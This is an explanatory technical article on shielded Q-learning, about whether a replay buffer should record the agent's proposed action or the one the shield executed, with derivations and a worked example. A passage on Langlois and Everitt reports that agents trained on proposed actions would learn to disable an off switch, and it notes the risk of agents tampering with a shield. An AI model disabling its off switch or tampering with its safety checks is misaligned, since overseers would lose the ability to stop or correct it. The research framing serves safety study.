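# Which action a shielded Q-learning agent should store in its replay buffer: the one it proposed or the one that was executed

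## The problem: one step, two actions, one record

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trying actions and observing what follows. Without a shield, the agent learns that an action is harmful by taking it. A shield checks each action the agent proposes before it is executed, and replaces any it judges unsafe with a safe one.

Many agents also keep a log and train on entries drawn from it, often long after the events recorded. Each entry holds a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. When a shield replaces the agent's proposed action, the entry could store either the proposed action or the one the environment received. The choice determines which of the agent's estimates the step will correct, and designers of shielded agents have made it in several ways.

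### Q-values and their updates

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. A heater uses energy at a rate that depends on the water level, but the agent does not know in advance how. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the water level and how long the valve has been in its current position. The agent has two *actions*, setting the valve open or closed for the next second. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number that in this example is higher when the heater uses less energy.

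The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward n steps from now is weighted by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, assigns a number, called a Q-value, to every pair of state and action. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) defines the Q-value as the expected discounted reward for executing the action in that state and following a given policy from then on. Once the agent has the Q-values of the best possible policy, it can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

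The agent starts with arbitrary Q-values and corrects them one step at a time. Suppose that it carries out action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then applies the rule

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b)]

The expression in square brackets is the *learning target*. It is the reward just received plus the agent's highest current value estimate for any action b available in the next state, discounted by γ. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target. If the old estimate is 10, the reward is 2, the highest estimate in the next state is 12, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, then the target is 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. The update raises the estimate from 10 to 10.28 and leaves every other entry in the table unchanged.

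Watkins and Dayan proved that these estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, learning rates are suitable, and the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action in every state infinitely often. The agent cannot meet the last condition for actions that a shield blocks. The proof does not require the steps to form a continuous sequence, so the agent may learn from them out of order.

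### What a deep Q-network adds

A table is workable for a small water tank and hopeless for a screen full of pixels. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a neural network in its place and called the result a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network takes the state as input and has a separate output for each action, so a single pass yields the Q-values of all the actions at once. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the learning target and one of these outputs, namely the output for the action named in the record. (The outputs share most of their weights, so the others shift somewhat too.)

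After each step, the agent stores a record (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, and for each update it draws a small random sample of these records. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames of play and drew 32 records at a time. Random sampling helps because consecutive steps are very similar, which makes them poor training data when taken in order. Replay also lets the agent use each step in many updates. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) lists the repeated use of rare experience among the benefits of replay, and credits the technique to work that Lin published in 1992. But if a record contains the wrong action, the agent may train on the error repeatedly until newer records replace it.

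The 2013 algorithm computed its learning targets with the same network it was training. Later versions of DQN use a *target network*, a second copy whose weights stay fixed between refreshes, so that the target does not shift with every update. Both approaches take the maximum Q-value over all actions in the next state and drop that term when the recorded step ended the episode, leaving only the reward as the target.

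Most of the buffer consists of actions that the current network would not choose. Earlier versions of the network chose some of them, and others are random because a DQN usually explores with an ε-greedy rule. It takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there, so a tenth of choices were still random late in training.

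Q-learning can use such data because it is an *off-policy* method. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) write in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that its update rule "need not have any relation to the learning policy", the policy that selects the actions. This works because what the tank does after the valve closes depends on the state and the valve, not on whether the command came from a good policy, a bad policy, a random draw or a shield. A record of a closed valve is therefore sound evidence about what closing the valve does.

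In the same paper, Singh and colleagues describe off-policy algorithms as able to learn from "hypothetical" actions, meaning actions other than those the agent executed. In Q-learning, these actions appear only in the maximum over the next state's Q-values, and the rule updates the Q-value of the action taken. Their description therefore doesn't justify storing a blocked action as the one taken. (Sarsa, the *on-policy* method they compare with Q-learning, has no hypothetical actions because its target uses the Q-value of the action the agent actually chooses next.) Off-policy learning allows the action in a record to come from any source, but this doesn't ensure that the agent can learn correctly from a record that pairs one action with the consequences of another.

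### Shields and their substitutes

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield before learning begins, from a formal statement of the safety rules and a simplified model of the environment. The rules for the tank are that it must never overflow or run dry and that its valve, once switched, must keep its position for at least three seconds. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. In what they call *post-posed* shielding, the agent chooses an action first, and the shield then passes it through if it is safe or overrides it if it is unsafe.

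A *preemptive* shield instead gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. The executed action is then always the one the agent proposed, so with discrete actions there is only one action to store.

A shield may block an action that would have done no harm. At 95 litres, the agent could open the valve safely if water happened to flow out as fast as it came in, but the shield blocks the action because it has to allow for the worst case. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines a safety check as one that may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. A penalty for a blocked action is therefore based on the shield's decision rather than on an observed accident.

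When the shield rejects an action, it must replace it, and there are four common ways to choose the replacement. The simplest is a fixed fallback. The basic shield of Alshiekh and colleagues executes an "arbitrary but fixed" safe action, and Krasowski and colleagues describe a failsafe controller, which they consider the only feasible option when there is no time to work out the full set of safe actions. A second way is to draw a safe action at random.

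In another method, used by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the first safe one. A DQN's outputs already provide this ranking. If the list covers every action and the agent is not exploring, the executed action is the one the agent would have picked under a preemptive shield, though the agent may still log its first choice. The last method, projection, executes the safe action nearest to the proposed one. It needs a measure of distance between actions, which is natural for steering angles or motor torques but may not exist for the discrete actions a DQN uses.

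The choice of substitute action affects what the buffer will contain. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a failsafe controller makes the agent explore the failsafe action more than the others, whereas random sampling raises the probability of all safe actions equally. Alshiekh and colleagues' convergence argument requires that the rule for choosing substitutes, random or not, stay constant over time.

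### One intervention and its possible records

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the valve has been closed for a minute. The agent computes a higher Q-value for "open" than for "closed", so it proposes "open". The shield overrides this and keeps the valve closed. Over the next second the level falls to 94.5 litres and the agent receives a reward of 2. Write s for the state at 95 litres, s′ for the state at 94.5, r for the reward, p for the proposed action (open), e for the executed action (closed) and c for a penalty greater than zero. The buffer can store this step in any of the following forms.

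| Record | What the agent stores | Name used by Krasowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executed record | (s, e, r, s′) | safe action |
| Proposed record | (s, p, r, s′) | naive |
| Penalised proposed record | (s, p, r − c, s′) | adaption penalty |
| Fictitious transition | (s, p, −c, end of episode) | none |
| Paired records | (s, e, r, s′) together with (s, p, r − c, s′) or (s, p, −c, end of episode) | both (with the penalised record only) |

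The executed record describes what happened in the tank. If the best Q-value at 94.5 litres is 12 and γ is again 0.9, training on this record moves the estimate for "closed" towards 12.8 and, in a tabular agent, leaves the estimate for "open" unchanged. The proposed record applies the same target of 12.8 to "open", so the agent credits an open valve with the results of a closed one. A penalty of 5 lowers the target for "open" to 7.8, but this still includes 10.8 points of future reward that the agent can expect only because the shield kept the valve shut.

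A fictitious transition records the blocked action as ending the episode, although the real episode continues. The target therefore includes no future value, and for "open" it is −5. Neither the reward nor the ending is observed. Krasowski and colleagues do not include this form among their four, all of which keep the next state that the environment returned. Because a fictitious transition does not describe the step that took place, agents usually store it alongside an executed record rather than in place of one. Either version of the paired records corrects both estimates after a single intervention.

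When the shield does not intervene, p and e are the same action, no penalty applies, and every scheme stores the same tuple. How much the choice matters therefore depends on the *intervention rate*, the share of steps on which the shield changes the action.

A designer who doesn't consider the question will probably store the proposed action. In the algorithm of Mnih and colleagues, a single variable holds the action that the agent selects, executes and stores, because without a shield these are all the same action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider it an advantage of post-posed shielding that the agent doesn't need to know about the shield. But an agent that doesn't know about the shield can log only the action it proposed. To store the executed action, it needs a signal from the shield that identifies any replacement.

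Krasowski and colleagues expect the naive tuple to benefit on-policy methods, which train on the decisions of the current policy. They suggest that the safe action tuple may suit off-policy methods better, since these can learn from actions the policy did not produce. By that reasoning, a DQN, which is off-policy, may do better if it stores the executed action.

The value given to a blocked action can also spread to other states. When another record leads to the 95-litre state, its learning target uses the maximum Q-value over both valve positions there, including the one the shield would block. Krasowski and colleagues restrict this maximum to safe actions in their account of preemptive shielding for DQN. This *masked maximum* keeps the Q-values of blocked actions out of the targets. A designer can use it with a post-posed shield too, if the shield can identify which actions are safe in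 the next state.

### The question as Alshiekh and colleagues posed it

Alshiekh and colleagues raised the problem in the same paper that introduced the tank, which appeared as a preprint in 2017 and at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018. In their scheme, the shield passes the executed action back to the agent, which updates that action's value using the observed reward. They treat this update as largely settled but leave open what reward the *blocked* action should receive, and they discuss two answers.

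The first option is to punish the proposed action with a negative reward chosen by the designer. The agent then learns that the action is unsafe in that state without ever carrying it out. However, the final policy may still include unsafe actions.

The second is to give the blocked action the same reward that the substitute earned. An unsafe action may well then become part of the agent's optimal policy. In their view this "does not pose a problem", because the shield always replaces such an action with a safe one, so the agent never has to learn to avoid it.

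The shield has to stay on after training ends, whichever action the buffer stores. An agent trained on executed actions may routinely propose unsafe ones and relies on the shield to replace them with safe ones. Storing proposed actions gives the agent some aversion to blocked actions, but there is no proof that it will avoid them.

The agent can make more updates per step when it submits a ranked list of actions. If it submits three actions and the shield rejects them all, it can make four updates: one for each rejected action and one for the substitute. The experiments used lists of one and three actions, with and without punishment, in a small grid world.

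Their question is therefore narrower than whether to store the proposed or the executed record. They always keep the update for the executed action and ask what to add to it, so their options don't include storing the proposed record alone. They also specify a reward for the punishment but no next state. An implementer could read the punishment as a penalised proposed record, with the future value of s′ included, or as a fictitious transition that ends the episode. In the tank, those two readings produced targets of 7.8 and −5.

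Eight years later, two of the same researchers, Bettina Könighofer and Roderick Bloem, wrote *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with three other colleagues. They warn that a post-posed shield can disrupt the association between an action and its reward, and they recommend tying the reward to the action that the shield chose. This corresponds to the executed record, and they do not mention a second update for the blocked action. They do not test the advice, since both of their demonstrations use preemptive shields.

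## Theory: what each record teaches about the blocked action

A Q-value is an expected return in a particular environment, so whether a record is correct depends on which environment the agent is learning about. A shielded agent could be learning about either of two. The *unshielded process* is the environment alone, which responds to executed actions. The *shielded process* is the environment combined with the shield, which responds to the agent's proposals. When the tank holds 95 litres, opening the valve tends to raise the water level in the unshielded process. In the shielded process, proposing to open the valve lets the level fall, because the shield keeps the valve closed.

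### From one process to the other

Both are *Markov decision processes*, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. The current state and action determine the expected reward and the probability of each next state, by rules that do not change over time. Here, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that executing action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the expected reward.

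Krasowski and colleagues derive the shielded process from the unshielded one in an appendix. Let ρ(e | s) be the probability that the shield, having refused an action in state s, executes the safe action e in its place. The subscript φ marks the shielded process. If the shield allows a, nothing changes:

T_φ(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′)

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, a)

If the shield blocks a, the agent gets a mixture of what the possible substitutes would do:

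T_φ(s, a, s′) = sum over e of ρ(e | s) · T(s, e, s′)

r_φ(s, a) = sum over e of ρ(e | s) · r(s, e)

These formulas generalise a construction from *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton et al., 2020), in which the shield picks uniformly at random among the n safe actions, so ρ is 1/n for each. With a fixed fallback, ρ is 1 for the fallback action and 0 for every other action. Under projection, the substitute also depends on the blocked action p, so ρ must be written as ρ(e | s, p), but the argument below does not change.

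Suppose the agent proposes p and the shield executes e. The environment draws the next state from T(s, e, s′), whatever the agent proposed. The executed record (s, e, r, s′) is therefore a valid sample of what e does in the unshielded process. It is also a valid sample of the shielded process, because the shield would have let e through if the agent had proposed it. The proposed record (s, p, r, s′) is a valid sample of the shielded process only, because proposing p leads to s′ with the probabilities above, but executing p would have had other consequences.

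So neither record gives false evidence about an allowed action. They differ only in the Q-value the agent learns for p. That difference could still affect the Q-value of any action that leads to s, because the learning target for that action uses the highest Q-value in s, which might be p's.

### The blocked action's value is an average

A short calculation settles what proposed records teach about p. Let Q be the optimal Q-values of the shielded process, and let V(s′) be the highest Q-value in state s′ over every action the agent could propose there. By definition,

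Q(s, a) = r_φ(s, a) + γ · sum over s′ of T_φ(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

For a blocked action p, insert the two mixture formulas and collect the terms that belong to each substitute:

Q(s, p) = sum over e of ρ(e | s) · [r(s, e) + γ · sum over s′ of T(s, e, s′) · V(s′)]

The shield allows e, so the expression in square brackets is just Q(s, e). Hence

Q(s, p) = sum over e of ρ(e | s) · Q(s, e)

The value of a blocked action, Q(s, p), is a weighted average of the values of its substitutes. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so Q(s, p) is never higher than the value of the best allowed action in s. V(s) is therefore the same whether the maximum is taken over all actions or only the allowed ones, and the learning targets for allowed actions are the same as if the blocked actions did not exist.

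This is the argument that Alshiekh and colleagues leave out when they say that rewarding a blocked action with its substitute's reward causes no problem. It also qualifies the warning from Könighofer and colleagues that a post-posed shield can disrupt the association between an action and its reward. A proposed record is wrong about what an open valve does, but it correctly predicts what happens when the agent *proposes* opening the valve. Under a permanent shield, that is the only prediction the agent needs to choose well.

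The rule for picking substitutes decides how attractive p looks. With a fixed fallback the average has one term, and p gets exactly the fallback's value. If the fallback happens to be the best safe action, p ties with it and the agent may go on proposing p indefinitely. Hunt and colleagues point this out: when a shield always maps unsafe actions to the same safe one, the two become "indistinguishable" and the agent has no reason to avoid the unsafe one. They prefer random substitutes for that reason, on the ground that an unsafe proposal then has a more variable outcome, which the agent will probably learn to avoid. For Q-learning, variance is not quite the right explanation, since Q-values are averages and take no account of spread. What puts the agent off is that a random substitute is usually worse than the best safe action, which pulls the average below the maximum. (If all the safe actions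 are equally good, the tie remains.)

Hunt and colleagues also show that the best policy in the shielded process earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the unshielded one. A policy that never proposes an unsafe action produces the same transitions and expected rewards in both processes, because the shield never changes its actions. Every policy in the shielded process also has an equivalent safe policy in the unshielded one, which takes the probability the original gives to unsafe actions and spreads it evenly over the safe ones, as the shield does.

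### Convergence with a fixed shield

The shielded process has the right optimal values, and Alshiekh and colleagues argue that an agent will also find them. They combine the environment and the shield into a single *product process*, whose state consists of the environment's state and the shield's internal state, such as a timer that counts the seconds since the valve last switched. The product process is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes converges on it.

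When Q-learning stores proposed actions, blocked actions also do not prevent it from meeting Watkins and Dayan's condition that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often. An action in the product process is a proposal, and the agent can propose anything, so ordinary ε-greedy exploration keeps sampling every proposal in the states the agent keeps visiting.

Alshiekh and colleagues require a fixed rule for choosing substitutes, which may depend on the environment's state, the shield's state and the ranked list that the agent submits. If the rule changes during training, ρ changes too, and the product process has no single set of transition probabilities. Ranked lists can violate this condition without anyone noticing. If the agent ranks its actions by Q-value and the shield executes the first safe one, the rule is constant given the whole list. But if the agent logs only its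 first choice, the substitute for a logged "open" changes with the agent's ranking of the other actions.

Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, extend the result to continuous states and actions. Their *filtered process* is the shielded process, with a deterministic rule that maps each proposed action to the one the environment receives. They prove that an algorithm which converges on stationary processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process. They also prove that if a policy is within ε of optimal in the filtered process, running it through the same filter gives a result within ε of the best safe policy. The agent needs no information about the filter. In their experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way committed no violations and matched or exceeded the final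 performance of unfiltered agents.

Their theorem assumes what they call a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can be kept safe forever. Real shields are often stricter, but the averaging argument holds for whatever set of actions the shield allows. With a stricter shield, the agent converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may perform worse than the best safe policy.

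### Shields that change, or that know more than the agent

The analysis so far assumes that the agent keeps facing the same shielded process. Switching the shield off after training is the most obvious way to break this assumption, and neither record makes doing so safe.

If engineers change which actions the shield allows, the two records part company. Suppose they relax the tank's limit so that the agent may open the valve at 94 litres. Old proposed records still pair "open" at 94 litres with the effects of a closed valve, and the agent keeps training on them until they leave the buffer. If the engineers tighten the shield instead, some old proposed records credit a blocked action with the outcome of a substitute that is itself now forbidden. That outcome may be better than anything the agent can still achieve, in which case the blocked action's value rises above the ceiling and inflates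 the learning targets of other states. Executed records survive both changes, since what a closed valve does to the water has not changed. (The agent must still take its maximum over the actions that the *current* shield allows.)

This concern applies to shields that learn. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that continually rebuilds a Q-learning agent's shield from the data the agent generates. If the agent stored its proposed actions, its replay buffer would mix samples from many successive shielded processes.

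Changing which action the shield substitutes does less damage than changing which actions it allows. Each proposed record still contains the outcome of some allowed action, so in the long run the estimate for the blocked action p stays at or below the best safe value, and the targets for allowed actions remain correct. But the estimate for p no longer has a fixed value to converge to. If the shield first substitutes the best safe action and later a poor one, the agent will keep proposing p because of the old results until it has collected enough new ones.

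The hardest case is a shield that uses information missing from the agent's state. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the agent to observe the shield's internal state. An agent that saw only the water level could not tell whether the shield would let it close the valve, because that depends on when the valve last moved. Its proposed records for "closed" would mix seconds when the shield allowed the action with seconds when it blocked it, in proportions that vary with the agent's recent behaviour. Alshiekh and colleagues make an exception for simple rules about the present moment, such as "the level must stay below 100 litres". The agent needs no extra information if its view of the environment already determines everything the shield tracks.

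Hidden information can bias executed records as well. Suppose the shield reads an outflow meter that the agent cannot see, and blocks "open" at 95 litres only when little water is leaving the tank. An agent that usually proposes "open" will collect most of its records of "closed" from seconds with low outflow. Each record is accurate, but low outflow is overrepresented, so the agent will underestimate how fast the level falls when the valve is closed. Its records of "open" all come from seconds with high outflow, so it will also underestimate how fast the level rises when the valve is open. Occasional exploratory proposals of "closed" reduce the bias but do not remove it.

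The earlier claim that an executed record is a valid sample of e assumed that the shield chooses e from the state and the proposal alone. That argument fails when the shield also uses a variable that affects the next state, a problem statisticians call confounding. Relabelling the record cannot fix this, so the remedy is to give the agent the missing variable.

### Executed records need a masked maximum

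An executed record never contains the blocked action, so in a table of values Q(s, p) keeps its initial value however long training lasts. If that value is below the value of the best allowed action, it does no harm, because it doesn't affect the maximum and the agent proposes p only when exploring. A designer who knows that all rewards are positive could start every entry at zero and rely on this.

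If the initial value of p is too high, it distorts both the learning targets and the choice of action. Every action that leads to s gets a target containing γ times this arbitrary value, which no experience will ever correct, and the error spreads to earlier states. The agent also keeps proposing p in s, the shield keeps executing a substitute, and the resulting record corrects only the value of the substitute. With a fixed fallback, the agent may execute the fallback in s forever, apart from exploration, even though it has correctly learned that another allowed action is better.

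The masked maximum has to deal with both. In the learning target, the maximum runs only over actions the shield allows in the next state:

r + γ · max over allowed b of Q(s′, b)

When it acts, the agent likewise takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value. Krasowski and colleagues describe both changes for a masked DQN and add that random exploration should also draw from the allowed actions. Masking only the target would give the agent correct values for the allowed actions that it then fails to act on, while an agent with only its choice masked picks among the allowed actions using corrupted values.

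With both in place, the blocked actions are no longer part of the problem. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise describe preemptive shielding as a product process from which the shield has removed the unsafe actions. Watkins and Dayan's condition then applies only to the actions that remain, and the agent can meet it. *RECREG* (2026) formalizes this with a "safe" version of the Bellman operator, the update that Q-learning approximates, which takes its maximum over safe actions only. The operator is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two tables of values shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. Applying it repeatedly therefore leads to the same table from any starting point, and that table holds the best values attainable under the restriction. The result assumes γ below 1 and rewards between zero and some finite maximum.

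*RECREG* also covers a shield that the system learns at the same time as the task. The set of safe actions then shifts during training, but if the set converges, the agent's updates come to approximate the fixed operator.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) reach the same remedy in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* by studying how projection affects the choice of continuous actions. The agent in their analysis learns accurate Q-values only for safe actions, because it has no data on others. Its highest Q-value may therefore belong to an unsafe action, for which the estimate is meaningless. Suppose an agent steering a car assigns its highest Q-value to a 30-degree right turn, but the shield permits at most 20 degrees. Projection executes the 20-degree turn, though the best safe action may be a slight left turn. Gros and colleagues conclude that projection is generally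 detrimental in Q-learning. They recommend optimising the Q-function directly over the safe set and applying the same restriction in the learning target.

They prove that this recovers the best safe policy if the Q-values are correct on the safe set. They expect the loss from projection to vary with the problem, but they do not measure it. Their one simulation uses a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly, rather than Q-learning.

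The conclusion of Gros and colleagues is compatible with the proof by Oh and colleagues that an agent can ignore its filter and still end up with the best safe policy, because the two results assume different records. Gros and colleagues assume values learned from safe actions only, which is what executed records supply. In the filtered process of Oh and colleagues, the agent learns what each *proposal* leads to. It learns that proposing 30 degrees yields the results of 20 degrees, and stops proposing it if the slight left turn does better. Projection is harmful when the agent's values ignore its effect, but including that effect removes the harm in the limit.

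*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses tabular Q-learning and restricts both the ε-greedy choice and the maximum at the next state to admissible actions. The flight controller also limits its choice to commands close to the previous one, so that the control surfaces do not move abruptly, but the learning target omits this second restriction. Omitting it is sensible if the smoothness rule only shapes exploration. If the rule stays in force after training, the learned values will be somewhat optimistic, because they are calculated as if the controller could choose any admissible command.

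To compute a masked target, the shield must list all the allowed actions in the next state, whereas a post-posed shield normally only has to check one proposed action and supply one safe alternative. When listing them takes too long, designers can replace the maximum in the target with the Q-value of the action the agent executes next, as Sarsa does. Gros and colleagues note that this needs no special care, because every executed action is safe. The other options are to store proposed records or to add a penalty record for the blocked action.

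### Agents that ignore the override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse a wider class of overrides that includes human interruptions, faulty motors and shields. In their version of Q-learning, the agent observes the executed action and updates that action's value. They prove that its Q-values converge to those of the process without overrides. The proof works because the equation that defines optimal Q-values contains the rewards, the transition probabilities and a maximum over all actions, but not the rule for overriding actions. The resulting agent behaves as if the environment always received the action it selected.

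The theorem requires that the environment receive every action in every state infinitely often, which a strict shield prevents. Langlois and Everitt caution that ε-greedy exploration no longer guarantees this once something can override the agent. Their result applies when a supervisor intervenes only some of the time. Under a shield that never lets p through, an agent with executed records and an ordinary maximum learns nothing about p, including its unshielded value. The masked maximum solves this problem.

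Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm for 100 million steps in two small grid worlds. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables a switch. In Whisky-Gold, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but random moves then often replace its own and make the goal harder to reach. Q-learning left the off switch alone, as desired, but made the mistake of drinking the whisky. Both results follow from recording the executed action. The agent attributes the outcome of each random move to that move, so it never connects the whisky with losing control of its moves.

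Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer could reverse this by recording the action *before* modification. The override then becomes part of the environment's dynamics, and a Q-learning agent would learn to avoid the whisky. By the same reasoning, it would learn that disabling the off switch increases its reward. An agent trained on its proposed actions takes account of interventions in general, including ones its designers would prefer it to ignore.

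A masked maximum has a similar effect for shields, even when the buffer stores executed actions. If the shield blocks the most rewarding action in some state, the masked maximum lowers that state's value, and the agent will prefer routes where the shield restricts it less. Designers usually want this, since a good plan for the tank has to allow for the valve staying shut above 93 litres. This preference becomes dangerous if the agent can tamper with the shield and the shield doesn't block the tampering.

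Recording the proposal works only when the override depends solely on the current state and the proposal. Langlois and Everitt built a counterexample in which a supervisor simulates the agent's policy before letting it act for real. If the agent would exploit a flaw in the simulated task, the supervisor forces it to abort the real one, at a reward of −3. The override then depends on what the policy would do in another state, so the transition probabilities change with the policy, whichever action is recorded. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor consistently caught it. The kind of shield described here checks one proposal in one state, so it avoids this problem.

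### How large a penalty must be

Storing the proposed action can leave the agent indifferent between a blocked action and a safe one, while storing the executed action leaves the blocked action's value arbitrary. A penalty fixes both problems, but how large it must be depends on which next state is stored in the record.

A penalised proposed record keeps the real next state. The penalty c comes off the reward, and the rest of the earlier calculation is unchanged, so

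Q(s, p) = [sum over e of ρ(e | s) · Q(s, e)] − c

The average is at most the best safe value, so Q(s, p) is below that value by at least c. With a table of converged values, any penalty c greater than zero is therefore enough to stop an agent that always takes the highest Q-value from proposing p. The targets for allowed actions stay correct because the maximum never selects p. Penalties received during exploration don't affect other values either, because Q-learning's target assumes that the agent will act optimally from the next state onwards. The size of c affects only the margin, which matters once a neural network replaces the table.

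Alshiekh and colleagues nevertheless warn that punished actions may remain in the final policy. This is compatible with the derivation, which applies in the limit of training to blocked actions that the agent has proposed repeatedly. After a finite run, some blocked actions will have few or no penalty records, and their values may still be too high.

With a fictitious transition there is no future value to add, so the value of the blocked action is simply

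Q(s, p) = −c

This number does not depend on what the agent can earn in s, so it may not be low enough. The designer has to ensure that −c is below the best safe value in every state where the shield might intervene. If all rewards are zero or positive, every safe value is at least zero and any c above zero will do. If rewards can be negative but never fall below −m, the best safe value could be as low as −m/(1 − γ), so only a c above m/(1 − γ) is certain to suffice. For a task with a reward of −1 per step until completion and γ = 0.99, that means a penalty of more than 100.

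A penalty that is too small encourages the agent to propose the blocked action. If a long run of negative rewards lies ahead, the best safe action might have a value of −60, while the blocked action is recorded as ending the episode at −10. The agent will then propose the blocked action because its recorded value is higher. The shield executes a substitute and the episode continues, but each attempt adds another record of an ending that never happened. The false value also enters the learning targets of earlier states, so the agent learns to seek out situations where it can trigger the shield. Storing the executed action in a second record does not prevent this, because that record corrects only the value of the substitute. A masked maximum, which is taken over only the allowed actions, prevents it and makes the penalty irrelevant to the agent's choices while the shield is on.

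SAILR, the algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), satisfies the condition by design. It switches to a backup policy whenever the agent proposes an action that looks too risky. In the training data, the proposed action instead leads to a state that the agent can never leave, with a reward of −1. All real rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no real course of action can be worth less than this invented outcome.

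They chose this construction so that the intervention mechanism can be removed after training, which proposed and executed records do not allow on their own. If the learned policy is within ε of optimal in the penalised process, its probability of reaching an unsafe state without any protection is at most ε higher than the backup policy's. (They weight this probability towards the near future, as with discounted rewards.) However, the learned policy's reward may fall short of any other policy's by up to 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that the mechanism would have interrupted the other policy, plus ε. An overcautious mechanism therefore reduces the agent's reward even after its removal, because the agent has learned to avoid every action that the mechanism used to block, including the harmless ones.

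## A worked example, and what a neural network changes

An environment with two states is small enough to check these results by hand. In state A the agent has a single action, which earns nothing and leads to state B. In B it has three actions, and each ends the episode. "Turn" is safe and earns 2. "Brake" is safe and earns 1. "Dash" would cause an accident with a reward of -100, so the shield replaces it with "Brake". The discount factor is 0.9. The best plan from A is to turn in B, so the correct value of A is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

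Suppose the agent keeps its Q-values in a table, with its estimate for dash starting at 5 and the others at 0. It explores often enough to learn the values of brake and turn.

### Executed records

Each time the agent proposes dash, it stores brake with a reward of 1. The estimate for brake settles at 1, and exploration brings the estimate for turn to 2. No record contains dash, so its estimate stays at 5. The agent therefore values A at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. In B it keeps proposing dash and earning 1.

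*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that tabular Q-learning from a fixed set of records converges to the optimal values of a slightly different environment, where any action missing from the records ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial estimate. The same reasoning applies to a shielded agent because its buffer keeps growing but never gains a record of dash. Leaving dash out therefore has the same effect as storing a fictitious transition in which dash ends the episode with a reward of 5.

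If the agent masks only the learning target, the maximum in B covers only brake and turn, and the value of A falls to the correct 1.8. The agent's behaviour does not change, because dash still has the highest estimate. If the agent masks only its choice, it turns and earns 2 but still values A at 4.5. That error is harmless while A has one action. If A had a second action that ended the episode with a reward of 3, the agent would forgo that reward to go to B, which is worth only 1.8. Masking both the target and the choice corrects the value and the behaviour.

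*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example for an agent without a shield. Ordinary Q-learning finds an unsafe path worth 3. If a mask applies only when the agent acts, the agent heads towards that path until the mask blocks it, then has to take a safe branch worth 1. Another safe route was worth 2. This agent overrates the early steps because it has learned the forbidden path's true value, whereas the shielded agent overrates A because of a guess it can never test. Applying the mask in the update fixes both errors. In the paper's tabular tests, this also took 25% fewer samples than using an infinite penalty for reaching unsafe states when there was one misleading branch, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten.

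### Proposed records and penalties

If the agent stores its proposals, each intervention records dash with a reward of 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first record lowers the estimate for dash from 5 to 4.6, and the fourteenth takes it below 2. From then on the agent turns, and its value for A settles at 1.8 without any mask.

If the reward for turning drops from 2 to 0.5, braking becomes the best safe action. The shield always replaces dash with brake, so both have an estimate of 1. This tie doesn't reduce the agent's reward while the shield is on. If the designer removes the shield and the agent breaks ties at random, it dashes half the time and its average reward in B drops from 1 to −49.5. With turn at 2, the same agent would have been safe without the shield, but only because turning happened to earn more than braking, the shield's substitute for dashing.

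The agent can break the tie by storing a fictitious transition alongside the executed one. In the fictitious transition, dash ends the episode with a reward of −10, so the estimate for dash falls to −10. The agent then turns when turning earns 2, brakes when turning earns 0.5, and avoids dash even without the shield.

The same penalty fails if every option in B is bad. If braking gives a reward of −30 and turning gives −20, the correct value of A is −18. But dash, at −10, looks like the best action in B, so the agent values A at −9. When it reaches B, it proposes dash, the shield brakes instead, and the agent receives −30, although turning would have given it −20.

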